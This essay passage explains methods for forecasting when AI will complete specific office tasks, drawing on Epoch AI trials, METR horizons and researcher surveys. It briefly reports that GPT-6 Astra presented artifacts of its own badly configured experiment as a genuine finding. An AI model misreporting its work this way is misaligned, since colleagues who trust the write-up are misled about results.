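The horizons themselves are much shorter than METR's, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded on just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while METR had measured a horizon of 12 hours for a model released in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% success, estimating horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's scale. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

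Part of the gap probably arises because OpenAI counts the hours of researchers who know their own code, while METR counts the hours of testers who are new to the task. If the gap stays constant, the method still works but the dates move later. At two doublings a year, starting from a horizon five times shorter adds 1.2 years. If Naam is right that the gap is growing for reliable work, forecasts for 80% success need a slower growth rate as well as a shorter starting horizon.

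Even within one company, the kind of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. Before using any overall trend, a forecaster should look for a success rate on the same kind of work, even a rough one from ten or twenty attempts by colleagues.

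## Setting a median and a range by judgement

Ho could follow the trend in METR's time horizons for the web page and for posting an article, but nobody has measured a time horizon for newsletter writing. He had to set the newsletter dates by judgement, as forecasters of most office work must do.

Extrapolation would have limits even with more data. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that it works best for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do or does very poorly, he recommends reasoning from the task's intrinsic difficulty, including how much training data exists and how much it costs to get feedback on the results. By this criterion, extrapolation suits newsletter writing, since Claude's article for Ho was at least readable, but the forecaster has no series of scores to extend.

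### From a failure record to three dates

The first step is to turn the failure record into a list of obstacles, each specific enough that a later trial could show whether it has been overcome. For example, "bad writing" is too broad, but a judge can check the next draft for "explains results without evidence."

The forecaster then picks a date and estimates the probability that each obstacle will be gone by then. The figures below are made up for an imaginary forecaster starting from Ho's article trial in February 2026.

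| Obstacle | Chance that it is gone by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Faulty charts | 90% |
| Explanations without evidence | 75% |
| Stiff prose and unexplained terms | 70% |
| Something the trial didn't reveal | 80% |

As with the parts of a split task, the chance that all four are gone is 38% (the product of their individual chances) if they disappear independently, and up to 70% (the lowest of those chances) if one advance removes them all. Ho's 50% for around that date is between the two. Repeating this for an earlier and a later date gives a rough curve.

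The last row of the table is the easiest to leave out, and without it the product would be 47%. Forecasters often can't see one obstacle until another has been overcome. For example, Ho could not discover that Claude put text in the wrong part of a graph until Claude had drawn some graphs.

Feedback can also fail in ways that a single trial won't show. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had already raised many of the same problems when reviewing their own work, but they added caveats and carried on in the same direction. A forecaster who allows two rounds of comments, as Ho did, should not assume that an AI will fix whatever a comment points out.

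The next step is to compare the task with similar ones that AI has recently learned to do. Charts were a weak point in Ho's trial in February, but by October Hong and colleagues had found that basic charts were mostly solved. AI can apparently overcome a weakness of this kind in about eight months.

The forecaster should look just as hard for similar tasks that AI still fails. Hong and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic, but the result contained too much information to communicate anything well. This suggests that examples alone may not teach a model someone's preferences as easily as Ho had hoped.

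These comparisons are less useful for distant dates. Erdil reproduces a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and couldn't do, and the table doesn't mention programming, answering questions, or generating images. Someone who looked only for tasks similar to those in the table would have missed most of what AI learned to do over the next nine years.

Finally, the forecaster writes down at least three quantiles, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, and the chance that AI never completes the task. To test the 90% date, the forecaster can imagine that it has arrived and the article is still unusable. If an ordinary explanation comes to mind straight away, the date is probably too early.

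### Would AI companies neglect writing?

Ho expected writing to come late partly because AI companies would concentrate on more lucrative work. Multiplying his job counts by median pay gives about $226 billion a year for software engineers, roughly nine times the $25 billion for writers.

The figure for writers is too low for this purpose. Epoch AI built it from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories for authors, technical writers, editors and journalists, so it leaves out researchers like Ho, who write articles as part of their job. The gap of about $200 billion equals a tenth of the pay of 20 million office workers earning $100,000 each. If that many people spend a tenth of their time writing, the two markets are about the same size. Some of them also write code, which would widen the gap again, but the nine-to-one ratio clearly overstates it.

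Market size is also a better guide to the order in which AI will become able to do the tasks than to the dates. A company that spends nine times as much on coding as on writing may still spend enough on writing to make quick progress, especially if its total budget is growing fast.

AI companies do put some effort into prose. Ho himself mentioned GPT-4.5 as an example. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's announcement that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable models. This is a sales claim, but it suggests Anthropic thinks customers care about clear writing.

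OpenAI's figures for its own research work suggest the opposite order. Between August and October 2026, its agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). This makes it harder to assume that writing will generally trail behind coding. It doesn't refute Ho, because a research team's communication tasks probably include plenty of short updates, which are much easier than a publishable article.

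### Is good writing too hard to measure?

Ho's other argument for a late date, that AI companies have no clear score for good writing, is stronger.

Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish* describes an academic with nearly 40 years' experience who had Claude Fable 5 write a paper that built on his own research. He found the prose frustrating to read and edited it line by line. When he asked Fable and many other AI models to compare the two versions, practically all of them rated his far worse. Training models on verdicts like these would move them further from what he wanted. But he was judging his own edit of a single paper, so the models may have been right.

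*Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing an academic paper?* describes an earlier experiment that took nearly two days of detailed feedback on several drafts to produce a paper close to ready for peer review. Two rounds of comments would probably not have been enough.

But most of the faults in Claude's article for Ho, such as missing survey questions and unexplained terms, could go on an editor's checklist, and a company could train a model to avoid them. Of the main faults, only the stiff prose is mostly a matter of taste.

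Companies can also learn from a noisy measure if they collect enough data. On GDPval, the experts' combined verdicts showed which models were better even though individual experts often disagreed.

Interpretation is probably harder to train than style or accuracy. A checker can see whether an explanation cites evidence, but judging whether the explanation is right takes much more work. Epoch's October tests included short research reports, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list interpreting results among the things models did poorly.

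The difficulty of measurement is therefore a fair reason to forecast a later date for the article than for the web page, and the wage argument adds little. Neither argument shows how long the gap should be. Ho chose about a year, but six months or three years would fit his reasons almost as well, so his forecast for writing needs a wide range around the median.

### What two points leave open

Ho gave only two points for each task. Two points determine a curve once the forecaster has chosen its general shape, but different shapes can give different probabilities for dates after the median.

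If we count years from 6 February 2026 and take "late 2027" to mean the end of that year, the curve for the web page has to pass through 10% at 0.9 years and 50% at 1.9 years.

A lognormal distribution assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. With m for the median and Φ for the cumulative bell curve,

F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

The spread σ comes from the 10% point. Φ reaches 10% at −1.28, so ln(0.9/1.9)/σ = −1.28, which gives σ = 0.58. The 90% point is the same distance on the other side of the median, at +1.28:

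t = 1.9 × exp(1.28 × 0.58) ≈ 4.0 years, or February 2030

There is a shortcut. The median wait is 2.11 times the 10% wait, so the 90% wait is 2.11 times the median.

The Weibull curve, which other researchers have used for failures within a task, can also describe the wait for a completion date:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Rearranging gives (t/s)^κ = −ln(1 − F). The right-hand side is 0.105 at the 10% point and 0.693 at the median. Dividing one by the other removes s and leaves (1.9/0.9)^κ = 6.58, so κ = ln 6.58 / ln 2.11 ≈ 2.5. Putting that back into either equation gives s ≈ 2.2 years. At 90% the right-hand side is 2.30, and so

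t = 2.2 × 2.30^(1/2.5) ≈ 3.1 years, or early 2029

Both curves match Ho's two statements exactly, but they describe very different beliefs about the years after the median.

| Web page | Lognormal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 90% date | February 2030 | Early 2029 |
| Chance that the task is still undone at the end of 2030 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Chance of completion during 2030 if still undone at the end of 2029 | 52% | 96% |

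The last row is the hazard, the chance that AI completes the task in the next period given that it hasn't done so yet. Comparing hazards is the easiest way to choose between the curves. The lognormal hazard eventually falls, so it better suits someone who might suspect a deeper problem than they had first thought if the task were still undone after four years. Someone who expects steady progress to keep raising the chance of success would be better served by a Weibull with κ above 1, because its hazard keeps rising.

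The gap is wider for the other two tasks. If Ho's median for the article is the end of 2028, the 90% date is January 2031 on the Weibull curve and April 2033 on the lognormal. For posting an article, the median is mid-2028. Taking that as the end of June, the 90% date is August 2030 on the Weibull and mid-2032 on the lognormal.

Vague wording adds to the problem. Ho also described the web page's median as "late 2027 or early 2028". Setting the median at the end of March 2028 moves the lognormal's 90% date by more than a year, to March 2031.

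Both curves also assume that AI will complete the task eventually. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance that it never will and refits the lognormal to the same two points, the 90% date is in September 2030. If the chance that it never will is above 10%, there is no 90% date.

All of these dates are consistent with what Ho wrote, so only a third stated date could have settled the tail.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

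A forecaster can find points on the curve by fixing a year and asking for the probability, or by fixing a probability and asking for the year. In practice the two questions lead to different curves, although they should lead to the same one.

The best evidence on how question wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Half of the respondents gave the probability of reaching a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the wording affected the answers to every prediction question in the first survey.

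Asking for years rather than probabilities made a large difference in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50% chance of this within 17 years among respondents who gave years, and within 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

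Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw survey answers. Respondents asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability at 20 years gave a median answer of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years.

Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the surveys give them equal weight.

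Ho used both versions of the question, giving a probability of 10% for a fixed date, the end of 2026, and then a date for a fixed probability, his median. If he is like the survey respondents, the 10% is too low or the median is too early relative to the other, and either would make the curve through the two points too steep.

The survey answers suggest how much this could matter. Among respondents who named years, the medians were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among those who gave probabilities, the medians were 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years. A lognormal through either pair of points has σ = 1.08. Combining the second group's 10% at 10 years with the first group's 50% at 20 years halves σ to 0.54. The effect on Ho's dates may be much smaller, because the survey concerned an event decades away and different people answered each version.

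A single forecaster can guard against this by writing down probabilities for the ends of 2026, 2028 and 2030, waiting a few days, and then writing down 10%, 50% and 90% dates without looking at the first set. If the six points don't fit one smooth curve, the forecaster has to decide which ones to change.

The description of the event matters even more than the form of the question. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

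Grace and colleagues could not explain this gap, but they suggest several possible reasons. One is that thinking about specific cases may have made respondents more cautious. Before the question about every occupation, they had to forecast four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name a job that would be among the last to go. If this did make them more cautious, listing obstacles before setting a date will also tend to push the date later. That shift may correct the forecast or bias it, but a forecaster can measure it by writing down a quick date before starting the list.

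Forecasters who borrow dates from surveys also need to check how each survey defines success. The AI Impacts surveys ask when a milestone will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asks when somebody will have "achieved and made public" the milestone. This is closer to a completion date and could easily come a year or more after the feasibility date.

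### Fitting a curve to three dates

With three dates, the forecaster no longer has to guess the tail, but a standard curve may not pass through all of them. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, another common curve for waiting times, to each respondent's three answers. This curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three.

Adamczewski found that some of the fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years (odds of nine to one), but the fitted curve gave 99.98% (several thousand to one).

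The cause was the way the survey team measured the error. They minimised the sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, and 0.9 is about as far from 0.9998 as 0.5 is from 0.6. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead, which for a stated probability p and a fitted probability q is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

The log loss is smallest when q equals p. Fitting 0.9998 to a stated 0.9 raises the loss 0.53 above its minimum, while fitting 0.6 to a stated 0.5 raises it only 0.02. The log loss therefore penalizes the first error about 26 times as much as the second.

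The survey's combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski tried the log loss, several other distributions including the Weibull, and flexible curves that pass through every point. This is because most of the original fits were acceptable and there were many respondents. A person forecasting one task can't rely on other respondents to offset a bad fit, so the safest choice is to draw a smooth line through all three points by hand.

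The survey answers can also show how well two points predict a third. In the table, the 90% date is calculated from the other two dates, using the median answers of respondents who named years.

| Milestone (2023 survey) | 10% and 50% answers | 90% from lognormal | 90% from Weibull | Respondents' own 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do every task | 5 and 20 years | 80 years | 48 years | 50 years |
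| AI can do every occupation | 40 and 70 years | 123 years | 100 years | 100 years |

The Weibull comes very close both times. If Ho thinks about tails as these respondents did, his unstated 90% date for the web page was probably nearer to early 2029 than to 2030. That belief could still be overconfident, since people often give ranges that are too narrow. A forecaster with no firm view of the tail would therefore do better to use the later date.

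### Combining several people's forecasts

If several colleagues forecast the same task, the simplest way to combine their answers is to take the median of their medians. Another way is to average their probabilities for each year and read the median off the resulting curve. The two methods' results can differ a lot, especially in the tail.

Suppose three colleagues forecast when AI will write a usable newsletter article. Their numbers are invented.

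| By the end of | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2027 | 50% | 25% | 2% | 26% |
| 2028 | 75% | 50% | 5% | 43% |
| 2029 | 90% | 70% | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 | 98% | 90% | 25% | 71% |
| 2035 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 83% |
| 2040 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% |

The three medians are the ends of 2027, 2028 and 2035, so their median is the end of 2028. The average curve reaches 50% about six months later, in mid-2029. It reaches 90% at the end of 2040, whereas the median of the three 90% dates is the end of 2031.

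Ben is in the middle of every row, so taking medians reproduces his forecast. Chloe could move her median from 2035 to 2100 without changing the result. Averaging takes her doubts into account, but it also makes the late end of the range depend mostly on her, because once Ana and Ben are near 100%, the average can't reach 90% until Chloe reaches 70%.

In the survey, averaging respondents' forecasts put the 80% date for automating every occupation at 2843, because some still gave low probabilities for dates centuries away. Adamczewski preferred the median, which produces a narrower curve, but had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

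Averaging the years people give fails if anyone answers "never". The survey team recorded such answers as 100 million years, and the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years.

Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%. But with this method, a single forecast of 0% or 100% overrides the others, so Ana's 100% for 2035 would make the combined answer 100% whatever Chloe thought.

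For a small group, averaging the probabilities is the better default, because disagreement among people who have seen the same failure record is a reason to give a wide range. The group should publish the individual forecasts next to the average, as Adamczewski did by showing the range of the middle half of respondents, which was 1% to 60% for automating all tasks or occupations by 2048.

Before averaging the forecasts, Ana and Ben should ask Chloe what she expects to go wrong. She may have noticed an obstacle that they should add to their lists, or she may be imagining an article that has to be better than Ho's, in which case she has been forecasting a different task.

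## Revising the dates and combining them across tasks

Ho set his dates in February 2026. A forecaster has to revise dates like these as time passes and new models come out. The simplest revision uses only the fact that no AI has completed the task yet.

### When nothing has happened

If a task is still undone on date d, the forecaster removes the probability placed before d and scales up the rest. The new probability of completion by a later date t is

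(F(t) − F(d)) / (1 − F(d))

The numerator is the probability originally placed between d and t. The denominator is the total probability after d, including any chance that AI never does the task.

Suppose nobody has rebuilt the GATE web page by the end of 2026. Ho gave a 10% chance that it would be rebuilt by then, so 90% of his probability remains. Half of that is 45%, so the new median is the date when his original curve reaches 10% + 45% = 55%. On the lognormal curve through his two points, that date is late February 2028, only about seven weeks after the old median. The same calculation moves the median for the article from the end of 2028 to mid-February 2029, and the median for posting from the end of June 2028 to late September.

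The shifts are small because Ho expected this outcome. As failures become more surprising, the shape of the curve matters more.

| Web page still undone at the end of | New median, lognormal | New median, Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Late February 2028 | Early February 2028 |
| 2027 | Late November 2028 | Early August 2028 |
| 2028 | Late November 2029 | Mid-May 2029 |

With the lognormal curve, the median remaining wait is about 11 months at the end of both 2027 and 2028. A forecaster whose date slips by a year every year may look evasive but could be applying the same curve consistently. With the Weibull curve, the median remaining wait shrinks from 13 months to less than five.

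The formula also assumes that somebody has tried the task with a good system. If nobody has, an uneventful year shows very little.

### Why a near miss counts for more

A new trial can show how much work is left, which the passage of time alone can't. The forecaster compares how likely the trial's result would be if completion were close with how likely it would be if completion were far off.

Suppose a new AI model attempts the web page at the end of 2026. In one case, its page lacks only the comparison mode, and the projections match the real model's. In the other, the AI fails as badly as Claude Code did in February. The "before" column follows from Ho's lognormal, and the chances of each result are invented.

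| Completion in | Before the trial | Chance of a near miss | After a near miss | Chance of the same bad failure | After the same bad failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 44% | 60% | 79% | 5% | 8% |
| 2028 | 30% | 20% | 17% | 30% | 33% |
| 2029 or later | 26% | 5% | 4% | 60% | 58% |

Each "after" figure is the "before" figure times the chance of the result, divided by the sum of those products for all three rows. For the near miss in 2027, that is 0.44 × 0.60 divided by 0.34, or 79%. If the shape of the curve within each period stays the same, the near miss moves the median from late February 2028 to mid-August 2027, and the bad failure moves it to March 2029. Both shifts are much larger than the seven-week shift from elapsed time alone.

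The repair minutes and remaining obstacles in the failure record are better evidence of a near miss than the score. A high score is not enough because, as Hong and colleagues warn, a model with 65% of the rubric points may have earned the easy ones. In one of their tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models. The report may have looked nearly finished, but somebody would have had to rerun the experiment.

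### Treating each release as a trial

AI systems improve mostly when companies release new models, so it often makes sense to count releases instead of months. The hazard per release is the chance that a new release completes the task, given that no earlier one did. If the hazard for a whole year is H and there are k equally promising releases, the hazard for each is

1 − (1 − H)^(1/k)

If a forecaster counts six major releases a year, with five between Ho's trial and the end of 2026, Ho's 10% chance for that period is about 2% per release. If the task is still undone at the start of 2027, the lognormal gives a 44% chance that AI will complete it that year, or about 9% per release.

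The forecaster should decide in advance what counts as a major release. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows how an arbitrary way of counting trials can change the answer. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(n + 2) after S successes in n trials. If a region has had no earthquake for a decade, the rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade when the decade counts as one trial, but 52% when each year counts as one. Counting every minor update as a trial will cause the same problem.

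Sevilla and Erdil's replacement uses elapsed time: after w years without a success, the chance of no success in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/w). If the clock starts at Ho's trial, a task still undone at the end of 2026 has a 53% chance of being completed during 2027. If the clock starts a year earlier, the chance is 34%. They warn that the rule performs poorly when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, as in Ho's case.

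Tom Davidson offers a way to include an initial view of the difficulty. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, was forecasting AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but the arithmetic works for smaller tasks. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next one is

1 / (N + n/v)

The smaller v is, the faster failures lower the estimate. With v = 1, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is 50%. Eleven releases would take us to the end of 2027 in this example, so N = 12 reproduces Ho's median for the web page.

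Davidson's rule does not reproduce Ho's 10% for the end of 2026, however. It gives a 31% chance of success within the first five releases, and after five failures the chance of success at the next release falls from 8% to 6%. Ho's forecast implies that this chance rises from 2% to 9%. Davidson's rule takes into account only the number of failures. He acknowledges that its near-term probabilities are too high when existing systems are clearly far from the goal, and Ho had seen how far Claude Code was from a correct simulation.

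Davidson also tried models in which several steps have to happen in order. Their hazard starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines, which suits a task with several obstacles. The two kinds of model gave similar results by the time all the steps could plausibly have been finished.

Releases can also bring larger improvements than before. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) If Ho's curve assumed the old pace and progress after 2026 were twice as fast, the 14 months left until the revised median would become seven, and the web page's date would be late July 2027. Progress at three times the old pace would put the date in mid-May, and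 1.3 times would put it in mid-November.

I would not apply the full factor to office work. It comes from one company and a general capability index, and Naam found slower growth in the tasks that agents complete reliably inside OpenAI.

### Keeping the unfinished tasks

A forecaster who follows several tasks can pool them to estimate the hazard. Some of these tasks are censored, meaning that their completion dates are known only to lie in the future. Leaving them out makes AI progress look much faster than it is, because only the tasks AI completed quickly remain.

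The standard method is a life table, which counts how many cases are still open at the start of each period and how many end during it. *Describing Discrete-Time Event Occurrence Data* works through one for people leaving a job. At the start of year seven, 2,045 people were still employed, and 123 left during the year, a hazard of 6%. The records of another 280 stopped at that point. Those 280 count towards year seven but not year eight, which begins with 1,642 people.

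Here is the same method for ten imaginary office tasks:

| Release | Undone tasks tested | Completed | Hazard | Share still undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 70% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 58% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 35% |

One task leaves the study after the second release because its judge changed jobs. The last column is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies the chances of surviving each release. The whole study had six completions in 30 attempts, or 20% per release. Counting only the six completed tasks would give six completions in 16 attempts, or 38%.

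Pooling assumes that tasks leave the study for reasons unrelated to how soon AI would have done them. If the forecaster stops testing tasks that look hopeless, the estimate will be too optimistic. The 30 attempts are also not independent, because each model attempts every open task, and one unusually good model can complete several at once.

With a longer list, the hazard can depend on the kind of task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly uses logistic regression to estimate the chance that an agent ends a run at each step, given the model family and experimental condition. It treats runs still going at step 20 as censored. A task forecaster could replace steps with releases, and conditions with task traits such as "needs a browser".

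Sometimes the latest test is incomplete. Evaluators had assessed Claude Fable 5 on 218 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The Decoder gives the model's success rate as 16.1%, or 14.6% if every missing project is counted as a failure. Reporting both figures is easy and avoids guessing the missing results.

### Rules for retesting

A retest is only useful if the forecaster knows what changed since the last one, so the materials and help should stay the same. Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch's October tests, each model had its own workspace and Google account and received roughly the context a new hire would. It got one attempt per task and no human help. Those conditions are easy to repeat with the next model.

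The judge should stay the same too, and ideally should not know which system did the work. Replacing people with an AI judge to save money would be a serious mistake on some tasks. When the Remote Labor Index tried an AI judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 one about two and a half times too high, though it ranked the models correctly. When a judge has to be replaced, the old and new judges should both assess a few earlier deliverables.

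The task needs a new version because the answer may be in newer models' training data. Ho's newsletter article and his account of what Claude got wrong with it are both public. A retest in 2027 could use a later forecasting survey of about the same length. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, using ones from the previous three months.

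But a fresh version may be easier or harder than the old one. Epoch tested models on the video game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old, and on its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players also win more often there, so the difference doesn't mean that prior knowledge hurt the model. Running an older model on the fresh version shows how much of a change in results comes from the version.

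The scaffold, on the other hand, should be up to date, because people at work wouldn't normally pair a new model with last year's browser tool. Updating the scaffold makes it harder to tell whether it or the model caused an improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, for example, reports results for newer models that also had stronger scaffolds. Running the new model once more with the old scaffold, where it still works, helps separate the two effects.

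A change log should record each retest's date, model, scaffold, settings, task version, judge and price. It should also give the old forecast, the new one and the reason for the revision, because without a record the forecaster will probably remember the old forecast as more accurate than it was.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. With p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 if AI completed the task by the date, 0 if not), it is

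(p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, while a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.10.

Ho's probabilities for the end of 2026 are 10%, 5% and 10%. If AI completes none of the tasks by then, his average score will be 0.0075. If it completes only the web page, the average will be 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

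Three tasks therefore can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that things given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If the true chance for each of Ho's tasks were 30%, his figures would be far too low. Yet if the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three tasks stayed undone, which would make his score look excellent. As with failed runs, ruling out a true rate above 10% takes about 30 undone tasks in a row. Even 30 tasks amount to fewer than 30 independent tests if their outcomes all depend on the same few models.

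A forecaster can get somewhat more information from a small set of tasks by scoring every task at the end of each year. A task that is still undone at the end of 2028 counts as a definite "no" for that date, even though its completion date remains unknown. But the yearly scores for one task are closely related, so four years of them give much less information than scores for four separate tasks. The median date alone can't receive a Brier score, because a completion six months after the median may be consistent with what the forecaster expected.

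### When will AI do all three?

We can combine Ho's tasks using the lognormal curves through his stated points. The curves have spreads of σ = 0.58 for the web page, 0.71 for the article and 0.77 for posting. As with the parts of a split task, the chance that all three are done by a given date is the product of the separate chances if the dates are independent. It is the lowest of those chances if the dates are perfectly dependent, meaning that faster progress on one task always comes with faster progress on the others.

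| By the end of | Web page | Article | Posting | All three, independent | All three, perfectly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 2027 | 50% | 28% | 38% | 5% | 28% |
| 2028 | 77% | 50% | 60% | 23% | 50% |
| 2029 | 89% | 66% | 74% | 43% | 66% |
| 2030 | 95% | 77% | 82% | 60% | 77% |

The median date for AI to complete all three tasks is spring 2030 if the dates are independent and the end of 2028 if they are perfectly dependent. Using the latest of Ho's three medians as the date for the whole set assumes perfect dependence.

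Dependence has the opposite effect on the first success, lowering the chance that AI completes at least one of the tasks by the end of 2026 from 23% with independence to 10% with perfect dependence. It doesn't change the expected number of completed tasks, which is the sum of the separate chances. By the end of 2028, that number is about 1.9 out of three, and it may be the more useful figure for planning a team's workload.

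The dates are probably quite strongly related. If Ho misjudged the general pace of AI progress, he misjudged it for every task. Mertens and colleagues also found that performance tends to improve across many tasks at once, a finding that IBM's *AI’s advance is steady, not sudden, study finds* emphasises. But one task can still be delayed by an obstacle of its own, such as Substack's footnotes. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the waiting times, the chance of all three happening by the end of 2028 is about 35%. That correlation is a guess, though I find it more believable than either extreme.

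The guess about how correlated the tasks are matters even more for a whole job. If AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each of a job's 20 tasks by some date, the chance that it can do all of them by then is 12% if the tasks are independent and 90% if they are perfectly correlated.

### Why this does not date a job

A list of tasks describes the job as it is now, but the job changes when AI takes over part of it. In Ho's podcast example, suppose preparing an episode takes eight hours and recording it takes two. Once AI does the preparation, the same ten hours could produce five episodes, and recording would go from a fifth of the person's work to all of it. A forecaster who had left recording off the list because it seemed minor would have no forecast date for what was now the entire job. Ho's view, published by Epoch AI, is that bottlenecks can shift surprisingly far, though he expects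 the last of them to disappear eventually.

Somebody also has to check the AI's work. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey that Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos ran from 10 to 19 July, asking 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks drawn from O\*NET. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes. The 6% is the relevant figure under a strict standard of first-try success, although some of the minor edits may have been a matter of taste.

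Even when AI did most or all of a task, workers reported saving time in only 53% of cases, compared with 37% when it helped with part of the work. About one in six tasks in each group took longer than before. The survey doesn't show how much of that extra time went on checking, and some people may have chosen to do more or better work.

Twenty percent of surveyed workers said AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. The most common was data analysis, which 7.1% of respondents mentioned. AI did replace human work on these tasks, but the survey counts tasks and does not show whether the coworker lost any hours or moved on to something else. Epoch says the result does not necessarily mean workers were displaced.

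Adoption is still partial even where AI is useful. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that work, but only 10% said it did all or nearly all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, the share who said AI did all or nearly all of the work was below 7%. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because deployment depends on more than capability.

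The lag could be short in some offices. Epoch partly automated its basic charts within months of Ho's trial, and its staff knew exactly what an acceptable chart looked like. A company that has to change its contracts, software and approval rules first may take years. A forecaster can estimate the lag but should keep it separate from the completion date, since a new model can change one without the other.

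## How newer models have done on the same kinds of work

Since Ho's trials in early 2026, AI companies have released much stronger models, and two research projects have had people grade the models' work. Epoch tests models on its own office tasks, while the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI use freelance projects. Neither set includes the three tasks Ho forecast, but some of the work is similar.

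### Epoch's October tests

In the Epoch Automation Reports, the wider version of Ho's exercise, Hong and colleagues hold AI to the standard they expect of a human colleague. In October 2026 they gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, which Mantell and Stewart list as graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. The models had one attempt at each task, with the context a new hire would have and no human help. These conditions were stricter than those Ho set for his newsletter article.

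Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score at 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. No model reliably met that standard. Hong and colleagues would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In research design, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. GPT-6 Astra set too low a token budget in its experiment, which was worse than leaving the work unfinished because a colleague who trusted the write-up would have believed something false about the models being tested.

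Fable 5.1 could usually make a basic chart on the first try, but its graphic in Epoch's style was too crowded. An Epoch designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple chart. It is therefore better to forecast separate dates for drawing a chart that is already specified and for deciding what a chart should leave out.

Leaving basic charts out of the evaluation makes little difference to the average. Adding them as a twelfth task with a perfect score would raise it only from 65% to 68%.

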